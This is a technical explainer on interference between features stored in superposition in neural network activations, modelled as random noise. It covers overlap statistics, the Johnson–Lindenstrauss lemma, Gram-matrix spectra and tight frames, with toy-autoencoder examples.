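# Crosstalk between superposed features, modelled as random noise

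## What is crosstalk between features, and why treat it as noise?

Each layer of an artificial neural network outputs a list of numbers, called its activation. If the list has m numbers, the activation is a point in an m-dimensional space. Many researchers who study the inside of these networks describe that point in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or containing a curved edge, whose value the network stores as an amount of one direction in the space. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Some of the directions must then overlap, so a reading of one feature's value also picks up a little of the other active features. This unwanted contribution is called crosstalk, or interference in much of the literature.

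Crosstalk in a trained network is deterministic because the weights are fixed. The same input always produces the same disturbance. A good deal of theory still models crosstalk as random noise, treating it as a sum of many small overlaps with no pattern. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the sum arises.

### Signal and crosstalk

The usual illustration of a feature direction comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", gives the vector for "queen", as if "gender" and "royalty" were each a direction of their own. Write n for the number of features, $x_j$ for the value of feature j (zero when it is inactive) and $w_j$ for its direction, a vector of length one. The activation is then a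 weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j w_j$$

Only this last step has to be linear. A feature can depend on the input in a complicated, nonlinear way. The formula is still an assumption about networks, and it does not cover everything in them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites quantities in language models that vary along curved surfaces, and concepts that span several dimensions.

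To read feature i, project the activation onto that feature's own direction, that is, take the inner product of $w_i$ and $h$. The readout is "tied", because it uses the same direction for reading as for writing. Substituting the sum for $h$ gives

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

The first term is the signal, which is exactly right because $w_i \cdot w_i = 1$. The other terms are crosstalk. The inner product $w_i \cdot w_j$ measures the overlap between two features. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies between −1 and 1. Feature j disturbs the reading of i only if the two overlap and j is active on this input. Feature i can therefore have a reading above zero even when it is absent. As Elhage and colleagues put it, one feature activating "looks like other features slightly activating".

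The n-by-n matrix of all these inner products is the Gram matrix, G. Its diagonal entries are ones and its other entries are the overlaps. If W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, then $G = W^\top W$, the tied readouts are $Gx$, and the crosstalk terms are $(G - I)x$, where I is the identity matrix. Crosstalk would vanish on every input only if G equalled I, which is impossible when n is greater than m because G has rank at most m and I has rank n.

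Overlap between features is different from a single neuron responding to several unrelated features, though the two are easy to confuse. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. They store two features along the two axes of a plane, then rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the tied readout still has no crosstalk. Because rotation preserves inner products, crosstalk should be measured from the Gram matrix rather than from a list of neuron responses.

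### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Every pair has overlap −1/2. Suppose first that only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The activation is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The first readout is correct, and the other two are pure crosstalk. If feature values can't be negative, a decoder that replaces negative readouts with zero recovers the input exactly.

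When all three features are active with value 1, their directions sum to (0, 0), so every readout is 0. On feature 1, for example, the crosstalk is −1/2 − 1/2 = −1, which cancels the signal of 1. The activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. When only two features are active with value 1, their readouts are both 1/2 and the third is −1, so one can still tell which features are present, but both appear at half strength.

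Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same arrangement by assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. A dark red with only one third of full red lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't move the activation. But colours that mix at most two of the three each land on a different point. So the damage depends on sparsity, meaning how few features are active at once, at least as much as on the angles.

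### The toy autoencoder

Most results about crosstalk concern a small artificial network that Elhage and colleagues introduced. It is an autoencoder, a network whose task is to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input is a list of n feature values. Each is zero with probability 1 − p, independently of the rest, and otherwise takes a value uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, $h = Wx$. The same matrix, transposed, expands it again, and the output is

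$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here b is a bias, one adjustable constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average weighted sum of the squared errors $(x_i - x'_i)^2$ over all features, where each weight is the feature's importance.

Before the bias and the ReLU, this is the tied readout from above, except that training may also change the lengths of the columns of W. The signal then becomes $\|w_i\|^2 x_i$, and a feature whose column shrinks to zero drops out. A slightly negative bias pushes small positive crosstalk below zero, where the ReLU removes it. Elhage and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and discards the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, a network of 5 dimensions and 20 features begins to store extra features in superposition as the inputs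 become sparser.

The set-up is useful because the features are known in advance, so one can compute the crosstalk instead of guessing at it. Later papers change the details, so their numbers are not always comparable. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) allows separate matrices for compressing and expanding. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) makes all features equally important and draws active values between 0 and 2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict values to 0 and 1 and ask only which features are active. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024) skips training and picks the directions at random.

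### What the noise model keeps and what it drops

The running example is a layer with m = 1024 dimensions and n = 4096 features, which gives a load (the ratio n/m) of 4. Each feature is active with probability p = 1/256, and for simplicity every active feature has the value 1. On average 16 features are active, with a standard deviation of about 4, so inputs with 12 or 20 active features are not unusual.

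The Gram matrix of the 4096 features contains 8,386,560 distinct overlaps. There are about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> ways to choose 16 active features out of 4096, and each choice produces its own pattern of crosstalk on all 4096 readouts. A computer can calculate any one of these patterns quickly, but the full list would be far too long to produce and would explain very little.

Another reason to treat crosstalk as noise is that the decoder cannot separate it from the signal. Cowsik and colleagues point out that output i of the autoencoder receives only a single number, the signal plus the crosstalk, and has no other information to distinguish them. The crosstalk is a definite function of the input, but in their words, "deterministic, but complicated correlations act like noise". This argument depends on the decoder being weak. Shi and colleagues describe decoders that consider the whole activation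 at once and solve for a sparse set of active features. Under suitable conditions on W, such a decoder recovers the input exactly, so crosstalk that acts as noise for one readout is usable information for another.

The noise model replaces the table of overlaps with the mean, variance and tails of the summed crosstalk, where the tails give the chance of an unusually large value. Guo and colleagues write the variance as the product of the number of active stored features, the mean square of an active value and the mean squared overlap, so one average replaces millions of individual overlaps. In the running example, random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/1024, so 16 other active features give a variance of 16/1024 and a typical crosstalk of 1/8, against a signal of 1. The tails matter because so many features are inactive. With about 4080 inactive features per input, even if crosstalk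 causes a false reading in any given one only once in a thousand inputs, there are still about four false readings per input on average.

If the sum is close to Gaussian, its mean and variance determine the rest of its distribution, and the individual overlaps become what Cowsik and colleagues call "microscopic information". They tested this by building a set of weights by hand instead of training them. These weights had a regular, carpet-like pattern, unlike the irregular entries that training produces, yet their reconstruction error matched that of large trained networks. The overlaps therefore need not be random for the noise model to work, as long as no small group of them dominates the sum. The test covers only data in which all features are alike and independent, which is close to the most favourable case possible.

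The noise model ignores which feature disturbs which. This is harmless if activity is sparse and nearly uncorrelated, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, accept the noise model under those conditions. They then trained the toy autoencoder on lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia text, where correlations are strong. The autoencoder gave words that occur together directions that reinforce each other, so the presence of "December" contributes to the correct reading of "Christmas". This crosstalk is partly signal, but a noise model that includes only its variance would count it as error. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, go further and argue that superposition in large language models is not random, because they find that features with several seemingly unrelated meanings carry over from one architecture to another.

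### Random placement and random input

In this literature, "random" can refer to the placement of the feature directions, which is set once and stays fixed across inputs, or to the input itself, which determines which features are active and how strongly each time.

Averages over the two behave differently. Hold the input fixed and average over random placements: each overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, and the mean crosstalk is zero. Hold the placement fixed and average over inputs, and the mean crosstalk on feature i becomes

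$$p\,\bar{v} \sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an active feature. This is generally not zero. It is a constant offset peculiar to feature i, and a bias can remove it. In the running example a typical overlap is about 1/32 in size, a row of 4095 such overlaps with random signs adds up to about 2 in one direction or the other, and the offset is about 2/256, or 0.008. That is tiny next to 1/8. A large overlap between two particular features is a more stubborn problem, because it returns whenever the second feature is active, and no number of further inputs will average it away.

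The distinction also changes how much crosstalk a guarantee must allow for. Suppose no overlap exceeds δ in absolute value and k features are active with value 1. Edmonds notes that the worst input for a given placement can give all the contributions the same sign and produce an error of kδ. If the inputs are random, or if the placement is random and the inputs were chosen beforehand, he expects most contributions to cancel and leave an error on the order of √k δ. With 16 active features, the error is 16δ in the worst case and about 4δ in the random case. His argument for random inputs also requires each feature to have both positive and negative overlaps, a condition he does not state. For three evenly spaced directions in the plane, every overlap is −1/2, so the contributions cannot cancel whichever features are active.

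Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove both kinds of result. For a fixed placement with small, evenly spread overlaps and a random input, thresholding the tied readout identifies the active features with high probability as long as their expected number is at most of order m/log n. If thresholding must succeed for every possible set of k active features, the guarantee for random Gaussian directions covers only k up to order √(m/log n). A claim that a layer "can hold k active features at once" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it applies to nearly all inputs or to all of them.

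Radio engineers studied the same sum much earlier. In code-division multiple access, many users transmit simultaneously over the same band, each multiplying its symbols by its own code sequence. The receiver picks out one user by projecting the combined signal onto that user's code. Guo and Verdú, in *Randomly Spread CDMA*, write the result as the wanted symbol, plus interference from the other users, plus background noise. Users correspond to features, code length to the number of dimensions, and the receiver, called a matched filter, to the tied readout. Unlike the radio users, who all transmit in every interval, most features are inactive on any given input.

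Engineers often model the codes as random sequences, which is useful because of a property they call self-averaging. As the number of users and the length of the codes grow in a fixed ratio, performance stops depending on which codes the users happened to draw, so a typical draw performs like the average over all draws. Random matrix theory supports this for linear receivers such as the matched filter. For nonlinear receivers, Guo and Verdú assumed self-averaging and relied on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that still lacked a full mathematical justification when they wrote.

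## How much do randomly placed directions overlap?

Random placement draws each of the n feature directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in m dimensions. This model gives the typical overlap of 1/32 in the running example. It also gives the full distribution of a single overlap and the size of the largest overlap among millions.

### A single pair

The overlap between two random directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ doesn't change if we rotate the space so that $w_i$ points along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of $w_j$, and $w_j$ is still a uniformly random direction. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero. The squares of all $m$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square has mean $1/m$. The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt{m}$, regardless of the number of features. For $m = 1024$, this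 is 1/32, or 0.031, which corresponds to an angle of 88.2 degrees.

To get the full distribution, use a standard recipe for random directions: draw m independent Gaussian numbers $g_1, \dots, g_m$ with mean 0 and variance 1, then divide the list by its length. The squared overlap becomes

$$(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \frac{g_1^2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_m^2}$$

A ratio of this form follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, here with parameters 1/2 and (m − 1)/2. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give its mean as 1/m and its variance as

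$$\frac{2(m-1)}{m^2(m+2)} \approx \frac{2}{m^2}$$

The standard deviation of the squared overlap is about 1.4 times its mean, so the overlap varies a lot from pair to pair. Half of all pairs have a squared overlap below 0.46/m, and a minority with larger values raises the mean to 1/m.

The signed overlap is close to Gaussian. It is a sum over coordinates, $\sum_a w_{ia} w_{ja}$, in which each of the m products has a size of about 1/m and a random sign. Edmonds compares the sum to a random walk: m steps of length 1/m typically end about $\sqrt{m} \times 1/m = 1/\sqrt{m}$ from the start. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian. The products are not quite independent, because both vectors must have length exactly one. The Gaussian recipe accounts for this, since in it the overlap is $g_1$ divided by the length of the whole list. The numerator is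 exactly Gaussian. The length is about $\sqrt{m} = 32$ and varies by only about 2 per cent from one draw to the next, so dividing by it hardly changes the shape of the distribution.

The exact density of an overlap t is proportional to

$$(1 - t^2)^{(m-3)/2} \approx e^{-mt^2/2}$$

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every overlap between −1 and 1 is equally likely. As the dimension increases, the density quickly approaches a Gaussian. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, plotted the equivalent density for the angle and found it very close to normal from five dimensions on. Far from zero, the exact density falls slightly faster than the Gaussian, so the Gaussian slightly overestimates the number of large overlaps.

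Cai and colleagues also proved a result about the pairs within one placement. As n and m grow, the histogram of all the angles in a single draw approaches the Gaussian curve with probability one, however fast n grows relative to m. For a large layer the distribution therefore doubles as a head count. These are the expected numbers for the 8,386,560 pairs of the running example, calculated from the exact density:

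| Absolute overlap above | Angle further from 90° than | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 = 0.031 | 1.8° | 2.7 million |
| 2/32 = 0.063 | 3.6° | 380,000 |
| 3/32 = 0.094 | 5.4° | 22,000 |
| 4/32 = 0.125 | 7.2° | 500 |
| 5/32 = 0.156 | 9.0° | 4 |

But a bell-shaped histogram of overlaps is weak evidence that directions are placed randomly. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, scaled the input embeddings of several language models to length one and computed their overlaps. For GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, the overlaps have mean 0.27 and standard deviation 0.054, whereas random placement would give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036. After Luisto shifted and rescaled the histograms, they looked much like a normal curve, so a test of randomness has to check the centre and width of the curve as well as its shape. Embeddings represent whole tokens (words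 or pieces of words) and may each combine many features, so these overlaps are not enough to determine how features are placed.

### The largest overlap

A Gaussian variable lands more than c standard deviations from its mean, on either side, with probability at most $2e^{-c^2/2}$. One feature has n − 1 partners. The expected number of them that overlap with it by more than $c/\sqrt{m}$ is therefore less than $2n e^{-c^2/2}$. This bound falls to 1 when $c = \sqrt{2\ln(2n)}$, so the largest overlap of one given feature is about

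$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n)}{m}}$$

In the running example c is 4.2 and the largest overlap is about 0.13. The same calculation for the whole Gram matrix has about n²/2 pairs. The bound on the expected number becomes $n^2 e^{-c^2/2}$, which falls to 1 at $c = \sqrt{4\ln n}$. The largest overlap anywhere is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln n}{m}}$$

or 0.18 for n = 4096 and m = 1024. That is nearly six times the typical overlap, at an angle of about 80 degrees.

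Adding up the probabilities (the "union bound") does not require the pairs to be independent, but it gives only an upper bound on the largest overlap. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, proved that the estimate has the right leading size by showing that the largest overlap divided by $\sqrt{\ln n / m}$ tends to 2, provided that $\ln n$ is small compared with $m$. In the running example, $\ln n$ is 8.3, which is much smaller than $m$.

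Their more precise result is that m times the square of the largest overlap is close to $4\ln n - \ln\ln n$ plus a random term that stays of order one. The median of the random term is about −2.5. Both corrections lower the estimate, and the median largest overlap in the running example is about 0.167. About one random placement in twenty would contain a pair with an overlap above 0.18. The simple formula is good enough for rough work, though it tends to overestimate the largest overlap.

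### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Papers on superposition often use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to justify the idea of packing many features into few dimensions. Under the lemma, for any n points and tolerance ε, some linear map takes the points into a space of order $\ln n / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions and changes the distance between any two of them by at most a fraction ε, regardless of how many dimensions the original space has.

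To get from distances to overlaps, apply the lemma to the n unit vectors along the axes of an n-dimensional space, together with the origin. These vectors are exactly perpendicular. Suppose the map preserves all squared lengths and squared distances to within a fraction ε, and let u and v be the images of two of the vectors. Then

$$2\,u \cdot v = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - \|u - v\|^2$$

The first two terms are each within ε of 1, and the third is within 2ε of 2. So the inner product of u and v is at most 2ε in absolute value, and the n images are nearly orthogonal although they lie in far fewer than n dimensions. In the usual proof of the lemma, the map is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which sends the axis vectors to its columns. For features, this amounts to placing their directions at random and then applying a union bound.

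Edmonds takes the direct route and solves $\delta = \sqrt{4\ln n/m}$ for n. With probability at least one half,

$$n = e^{\delta^2 m/4}$$

random directions contain no pair with an overlap above δ. For a fixed δ this number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the chance that a given pair exceeds δ shrinks exponentially in m while the number of pairs grows only as n².

Elhage and colleagues cite the lemma and put the number of almost orthogonal directions at exp(m). This is right only as a statement about growth, because it omits the small factor δ²/4 from the exponent. With a tolerance of 0.1, the full formula gives 13 directions for m = 1024, far fewer than the 1024 perpendicular directions along the axes. It gives about 28,000 for m = 4096, and about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> for m = 12,288, the width of GPT-3. Luisto warns that the lemma tends to give poor estimates below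 several thousand dimensions. If someone did draw exp(m) random directions, the largest overlap would approach $\sqrt{1 - e^{-4}}$, or about 0.99, by Cai and Jiang's theorem for exponentially large n.

Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, showed that a cleverer map mostly cannot use fewer dimensions than a random one. For nearly every tolerance $\varepsilon$ of interest, some sets of $n$ points need on the order of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, even if the map may be nonlinear. The exception is a very tight tolerance, close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which matters for features because a typical overlap is also on this scale when the load is modest.

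Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, closed the gap. Apart from the trivial option of keeping all the dimensions that the points span, the number needed is of order

$$\frac{\ln(2 + \varepsilon^2 n)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If the tolerance is a multiple of the typical overlap, $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt{m}$, then $\varepsilon^2 n = c^2 n/m$, so the logarithm contains the load $n/m$ instead of the number of features. At a fixed load, some placement therefore keeps the largest overlap within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{m}$, however large the layer becomes. Under random placement, the largest overlap is $2\sqrt{\ln n}$ times $1/\sqrt{m}$, a multiple that grows with the number of features.

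Jain's construction repeatedly halves the number of dimensions. Each halving follows a random walk that stops changing a distance once the error in that distance reaches a set limit. This correction is not possible with independent draws. The proof leaves the constant unspecified, so it gives no figure for the running example, where the Welch bound shows only that the largest overlap is at least 0.027.

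### Mistaking the largest overlap for the typical one

The lemma bounds the largest overlap between any pair of directions. Only a few features are active on a typical input, and almost all of them have a typical overlap with the feature being read. Using the lemma's tolerance instead of the typical overlap therefore overestimates the noise, by a factor that increases with n.

An Alignment Forum post, *some costs of superposition*, made this substitution. It uses the lemma to derive a "typical noise" of $\sqrt{8\ln n/m}$ on one feature per unit of activation of another, which in the running example is 0.25 instead of 0.031. With 16 active features, the noise would be about 1.0 instead of 1/8 and would obscure a signal of 1. The post's formula for the maximum number of active features, $m/(8\ln n)$, gives 15, so an average input would already exceed the limit. The post overestimates the variance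 of the noise by a factor of $8\ln n$, or 67.

Two commenters noticed the problem. One pointed out that the root-mean-square inner product of two random unit vectors contains no logarithm. The other tried the formula on 100 features in 100 dimensions, where it allows fewer than three active features, although 100 perpendicular directions would let all of them be active with no crosstalk. The post's author replied that the lemma gives the worst case, and that it was probably wrong to assume that the typical case has the same order of magnitude when n is large.

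The largest overlap still matters for worst-case guarantees, since it sets the most crosstalk that any one active feature can cause in another. Even if the two features with an overlap of 0.167 are never active together, each adds 0.167 to the other's reading whenever it is active. This is only a third more than the typical crosstalk from 16 active features combined, so no single pair in a random placement of this size produces crosstalk close to a signal of 1.

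### Width matters more than the number of features

A third measure is the average, over all features, of each feature's largest overlap with any other feature. It lies between the typical overlap and the largest overlap of all. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses it to describe how crowded a set of directions is. The benchmark uses artificial data with known features to test sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to recover feature directions from another network's activations.

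For random placement this average has a closed form. Write $F_m$ for the cumulative distribution of the Beta law above, so that $F_m(x^2)$ is the chance that one overlap is at most x in absolute value. The n − 1 overlaps of a given feature are independent of each other under random placement, so the chance that all of them are at most x is

$$\left[F_m(x^2)\right]^{n-1}$$

The mean largest overlap is the integral of one minus this quantity, for x from 0 to 1, so it can be computed without simulation. In the running example it is about 0.12, slightly below the rough formula's 0.13. For the benchmark's own size, 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report about 0.15.

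They also offer a shorthand, $\sqrt{\ln n/m}$, which gives only 0.11 for the same case because it lacks a factor of 2 under the root. Including that factor gives 0.16, close to the exact value.

Either version supports the paper's main finding, that the number of dimensions matters far more than the number of features. The mean largest overlap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the width of the benchmark would halve it, from 0.15 to 0.075. The number of features enters only through the square root of a logarithm. With a hundred times as many features, $\sqrt{\ln n}$, the numerator of the shorthand, would rise by 21 per cent, from 3.12 to 3.78. The closed form gives a similar change, from 0.15 to 0.18. The paper gives the increase in the numerator as $\sqrt{\ln 100}$, about 2.1, but ln 100 is added inside the root, so the increase is only 0.67. This correction strengthens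 the finding, because about one and a half times as many dimensions would make up for a hundred times as many features. Even ten trillion random directions have a mean largest overlap below 0.1 in 6000 or more dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that an optimal placement would be only slightly better than a random one, which is hard to reconcile with Jain's bound when the load is low. They also use the measure to argue that their benchmark is realistic, since a value of 0.15 is roughly what a billion features would have in 2000 dimensions, about the width of the language model Gemma-2-2b. However, the two cases match only in their largest overlaps. The mean squared overlap, which determines the variance of the crosstalk, is about 1/768 in the benchmark and 1/2000 in the wider space. With the same number of active features at the same strength, the benchmark therefore has about two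 and a half times the crosstalk variance of the model it is meant to resemble.

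## What does the spectrum of the overlap matrix show?

Crosstalk adds up many overlaps, and two placements with the same histogram of overlaps can still differ in which groups of features reinforce each other. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G describe how the overlaps combine, and they also lead to a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any placement.

### Eigenvalues of the Gram matrix

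The tied readouts for an input x are Gx, and they usually form a different pattern from x. For some special patterns u, the readouts repeat the pattern multiplied by a number:

$$Gu = \lambda u$$

The pattern u is an eigenvector of G, the number λ is its eigenvalue, and the list of all the eigenvalues is the spectrum. Because G is symmetric, it has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and every input is a sum of multiples of them. The readout multiplies each part of this sum by its eigenvalue. A part with eigenvalue 1 comes back unchanged, one with eigenvalue 4 comes back four times as large, and one with eigenvalue 0 disappears.

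For the three evenly spaced directions in the plane, the pattern (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0. This is the input with all three features active, whose readouts are all zero. Every pattern whose entries add up to zero, such as (1, −1, 0), has eigenvalue 3/2. An input with only feature 1 active is a mixture of the two kinds:

$$(1, 0, 0) = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) + \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13\right)$$

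The readout removes the first part and multiplies the second by 3/2, which gives (1, −1/2, −1/2), the same readouts as before. These two changes to the input produce the crosstalk.

An activation with m numbers can carry at most m independent patterns, so at least n − m of the eigenvalues are zero. The other m are positive if the feature directions span the whole space. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. G has n ones on its diagonal, so the m positive eigenvalues sum to n and their average is the load, n/m. The running example has 3072 zero eigenvalues and 1024 positive ones with an average of 4.

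The nonzero eigenvalues also describe the activation space itself. They are the eigenvalues of the m-by-m matrix $F = WW^\top$, which mathematicians call the frame operator: if $Gu = \lambda u$, multiplying both sides by W gives $F(Wu) = \lambda (Wu)$. For any direction v of length one in the activation space,

$$v^\top F v = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (v \cdot w_j)^2$$

This is the total squared overlap of all the features with v, so a large eigenvalue marks a direction that many features use.

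### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Under random placement, W is close to a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states the classic theorem on such matrices, which Marchenko and Pastur proved in 1967. The histogram of eigenvalues depends on the random draw, but as the matrix grows with its proportions fixed, the histogram converges to a curve that is the same for every draw. For the nonzero eigenvalues of G, the curve is

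$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \left(\sqrt{n/m} \pm 1\right)^2$$

between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and zero outside them. The theorem assumes independent entries. Fixing the length of each direction makes its entries slightly dependent, but the limiting curve stays the same.

In the running example, the edges are 1 and 9. The density peaks at 1.8 and then declines slowly. About a fifth of the nonzero eigenvalues lie below 2, and another fifth lie above 6. The law describes infinitely large matrices, but a layer of this size follows it closely, and the largest eigenvalue in a single draw is usually within about 0.1 of 9. Random placement leaves some directions of the activation space nine times as crowded as others, even though it favours no direction.

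Under this law, the mean and variance of the nonzero eigenvalues both equal n/m, so their standard deviation is √(n/m), or 2 in the running example. The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(m/n), which shrinks as the load grows. With 100 features per dimension, the eigenvalues run from 81 to 121.

### The smallest possible total overlap

The sum of the squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared entries. The diagonal of G contributes n to that sum, and the rest is the total squared overlap, counting each pair twice:

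$$\sum_{a=1}^{m} \lambda_a^2 = n + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The m nonzero eigenvalues have a fixed sum, n, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Each is then n/m, and the squares add up to n²/m. Subtracting the diagonal gives a lower bound that Shi and colleagues trace to classical frame theory:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

A set of unit directions that reaches the bound is a tight frame. The nonzero eigenvalues of its overlap matrix all equal n/m, so F is n/m times the identity, and every direction in the activation space has the same total squared overlap with the features. Tight frames are easy to build when n is a multiple of m. In the running example, the 1024 axes and three rotated copies of them form a tight frame. Each of these four sets of perpendicular directions contributes one identity matrix to F, so F = 4I.

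The overlaps in a tight frame don't have to be equal. Shi and colleagues give the example of five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, where n = 5 and m = 2. Neighbouring directions have overlap 0.31 and the others −0.81, but the squares still add up to the minimum of 7.5. If all the overlaps in a tight frame have the same size, the frame is equiangular. It also reaches the Welch bound, because its largest squared overlap equals the average, which is the smallest it can be.

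For random placement, each squared overlap has mean 1/m, and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected total is n(n − 1)/m. In the running example this is 16,380, compared with the minimum of 12,288 for a tight frame. For any placement of unit directions, the total exceeds the minimum by m times the variance of the nonzero eigenvalues. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law that variance is n/m, so the excess is about n, or 1 per feature. In the running example, each feature's squared overlaps with the others sum to about 4 under random placement and exactly 3 in a tight frame.

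| Load n/m | Nonzero eigenvalues, random placement | Nonzero eigenvalues, tight frame | Reduction in total squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.17 to 5.8 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 4 | 25% |
| 16 | 9 to 25 | 16 | 6% |
| 100 | 81 to 121 | 100 | 1% |

The reduction is close to m/n for large layers. Compared with random placement, careful placement can therefore reduce the total squared overlap a lot when the load is low, but only slightly when it is high.

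### What pairwise overlaps hide

Suppose every direction in the running example leans slightly towards one common direction, raising the mean overlap from 0 to 1/32. Each overlap shifts by about one standard deviation, so no single pair looks unusual. But because all the shifts have the same sign, one eigenvalue rises to about 129, far above the random maximum of 9. Its eigenvector is close to the pattern with all features equally active. On an average input, the 16 active features now add about 16/32, or 0.5, to every inactive feature's readout. This is four times the typical crosstalk of 1/8, although a bias can remove the part that stays constant across inputs.

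The spectrum can also reveal groups of features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an evenly spaced triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis. If the features are listed in that order, the two groups appear as separate blocks in the Gram matrix. Shuffling the features scatters the entries of each block, and with thousands of features the groups would be hard to spot. The frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the axis, whatever the order of the features.

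An eigenspace is the set of all directions that share an eigenvalue. Ivanov and colleagues describe each feature by the fraction of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace, which they call its spectral measure. "Rock" lies entirely in the eigenspace of 3/2, whereas a randomly placed feature has a little of its length in nearly all of them. Two features can overlap only if both have some of their length in the same eigenspace. The spectral measure also gives a feature's exposure to crosstalk. If all features have length one, the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by a feature's spectral measure, equals the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including its overlap of 1 with itself. One divided by this sum is the feature's fractional dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues introduced to express how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. It is 2/3 for each of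 the hand signs and 1/2 for each side of the coin, and the five values add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

The fractional dimensionalities add up to at most m. Ivanov and colleagues prove this by comparing each feature's fractional dimensionality, which is 1 divided by a weighted average of λ, with the average of 1/λ under the same weights. The average of 1/λ is at least as large, and the two are equal only if λ does not vary for that feature. Summed over all features, the averages of 1/λ equal m when the directions span the space. If the fractional dimensionalities also add up to m, each feature must therefore lie in a single eigenspace. The features in each eigenspace then form a tight frame for it and are perpendicular to all the others. Shi and colleagues credit an earlier form of this result to Scherlis and colleagues in 2022.

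To test whether training reaches this limit, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3200 toy autoencoders with 1024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and values of p from 1 down to 0.01. The fractional dimensionalities summed to about m across the sweep. The fit was slightly worse for the sparsest inputs, where some features spread over many eigenspaces.

Even for random unit directions, the fractional dimensionalities add up to about n/(n + m) of the maximum, which is 67 per cent for 512 dimensions and 98 per cent for 16. Near-saturation is therefore good evidence of organized placement only in the wider networks of the sweep. The running example, with p = 1/256, is also sparser than any of these runs. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they verified saturation only in toy models.

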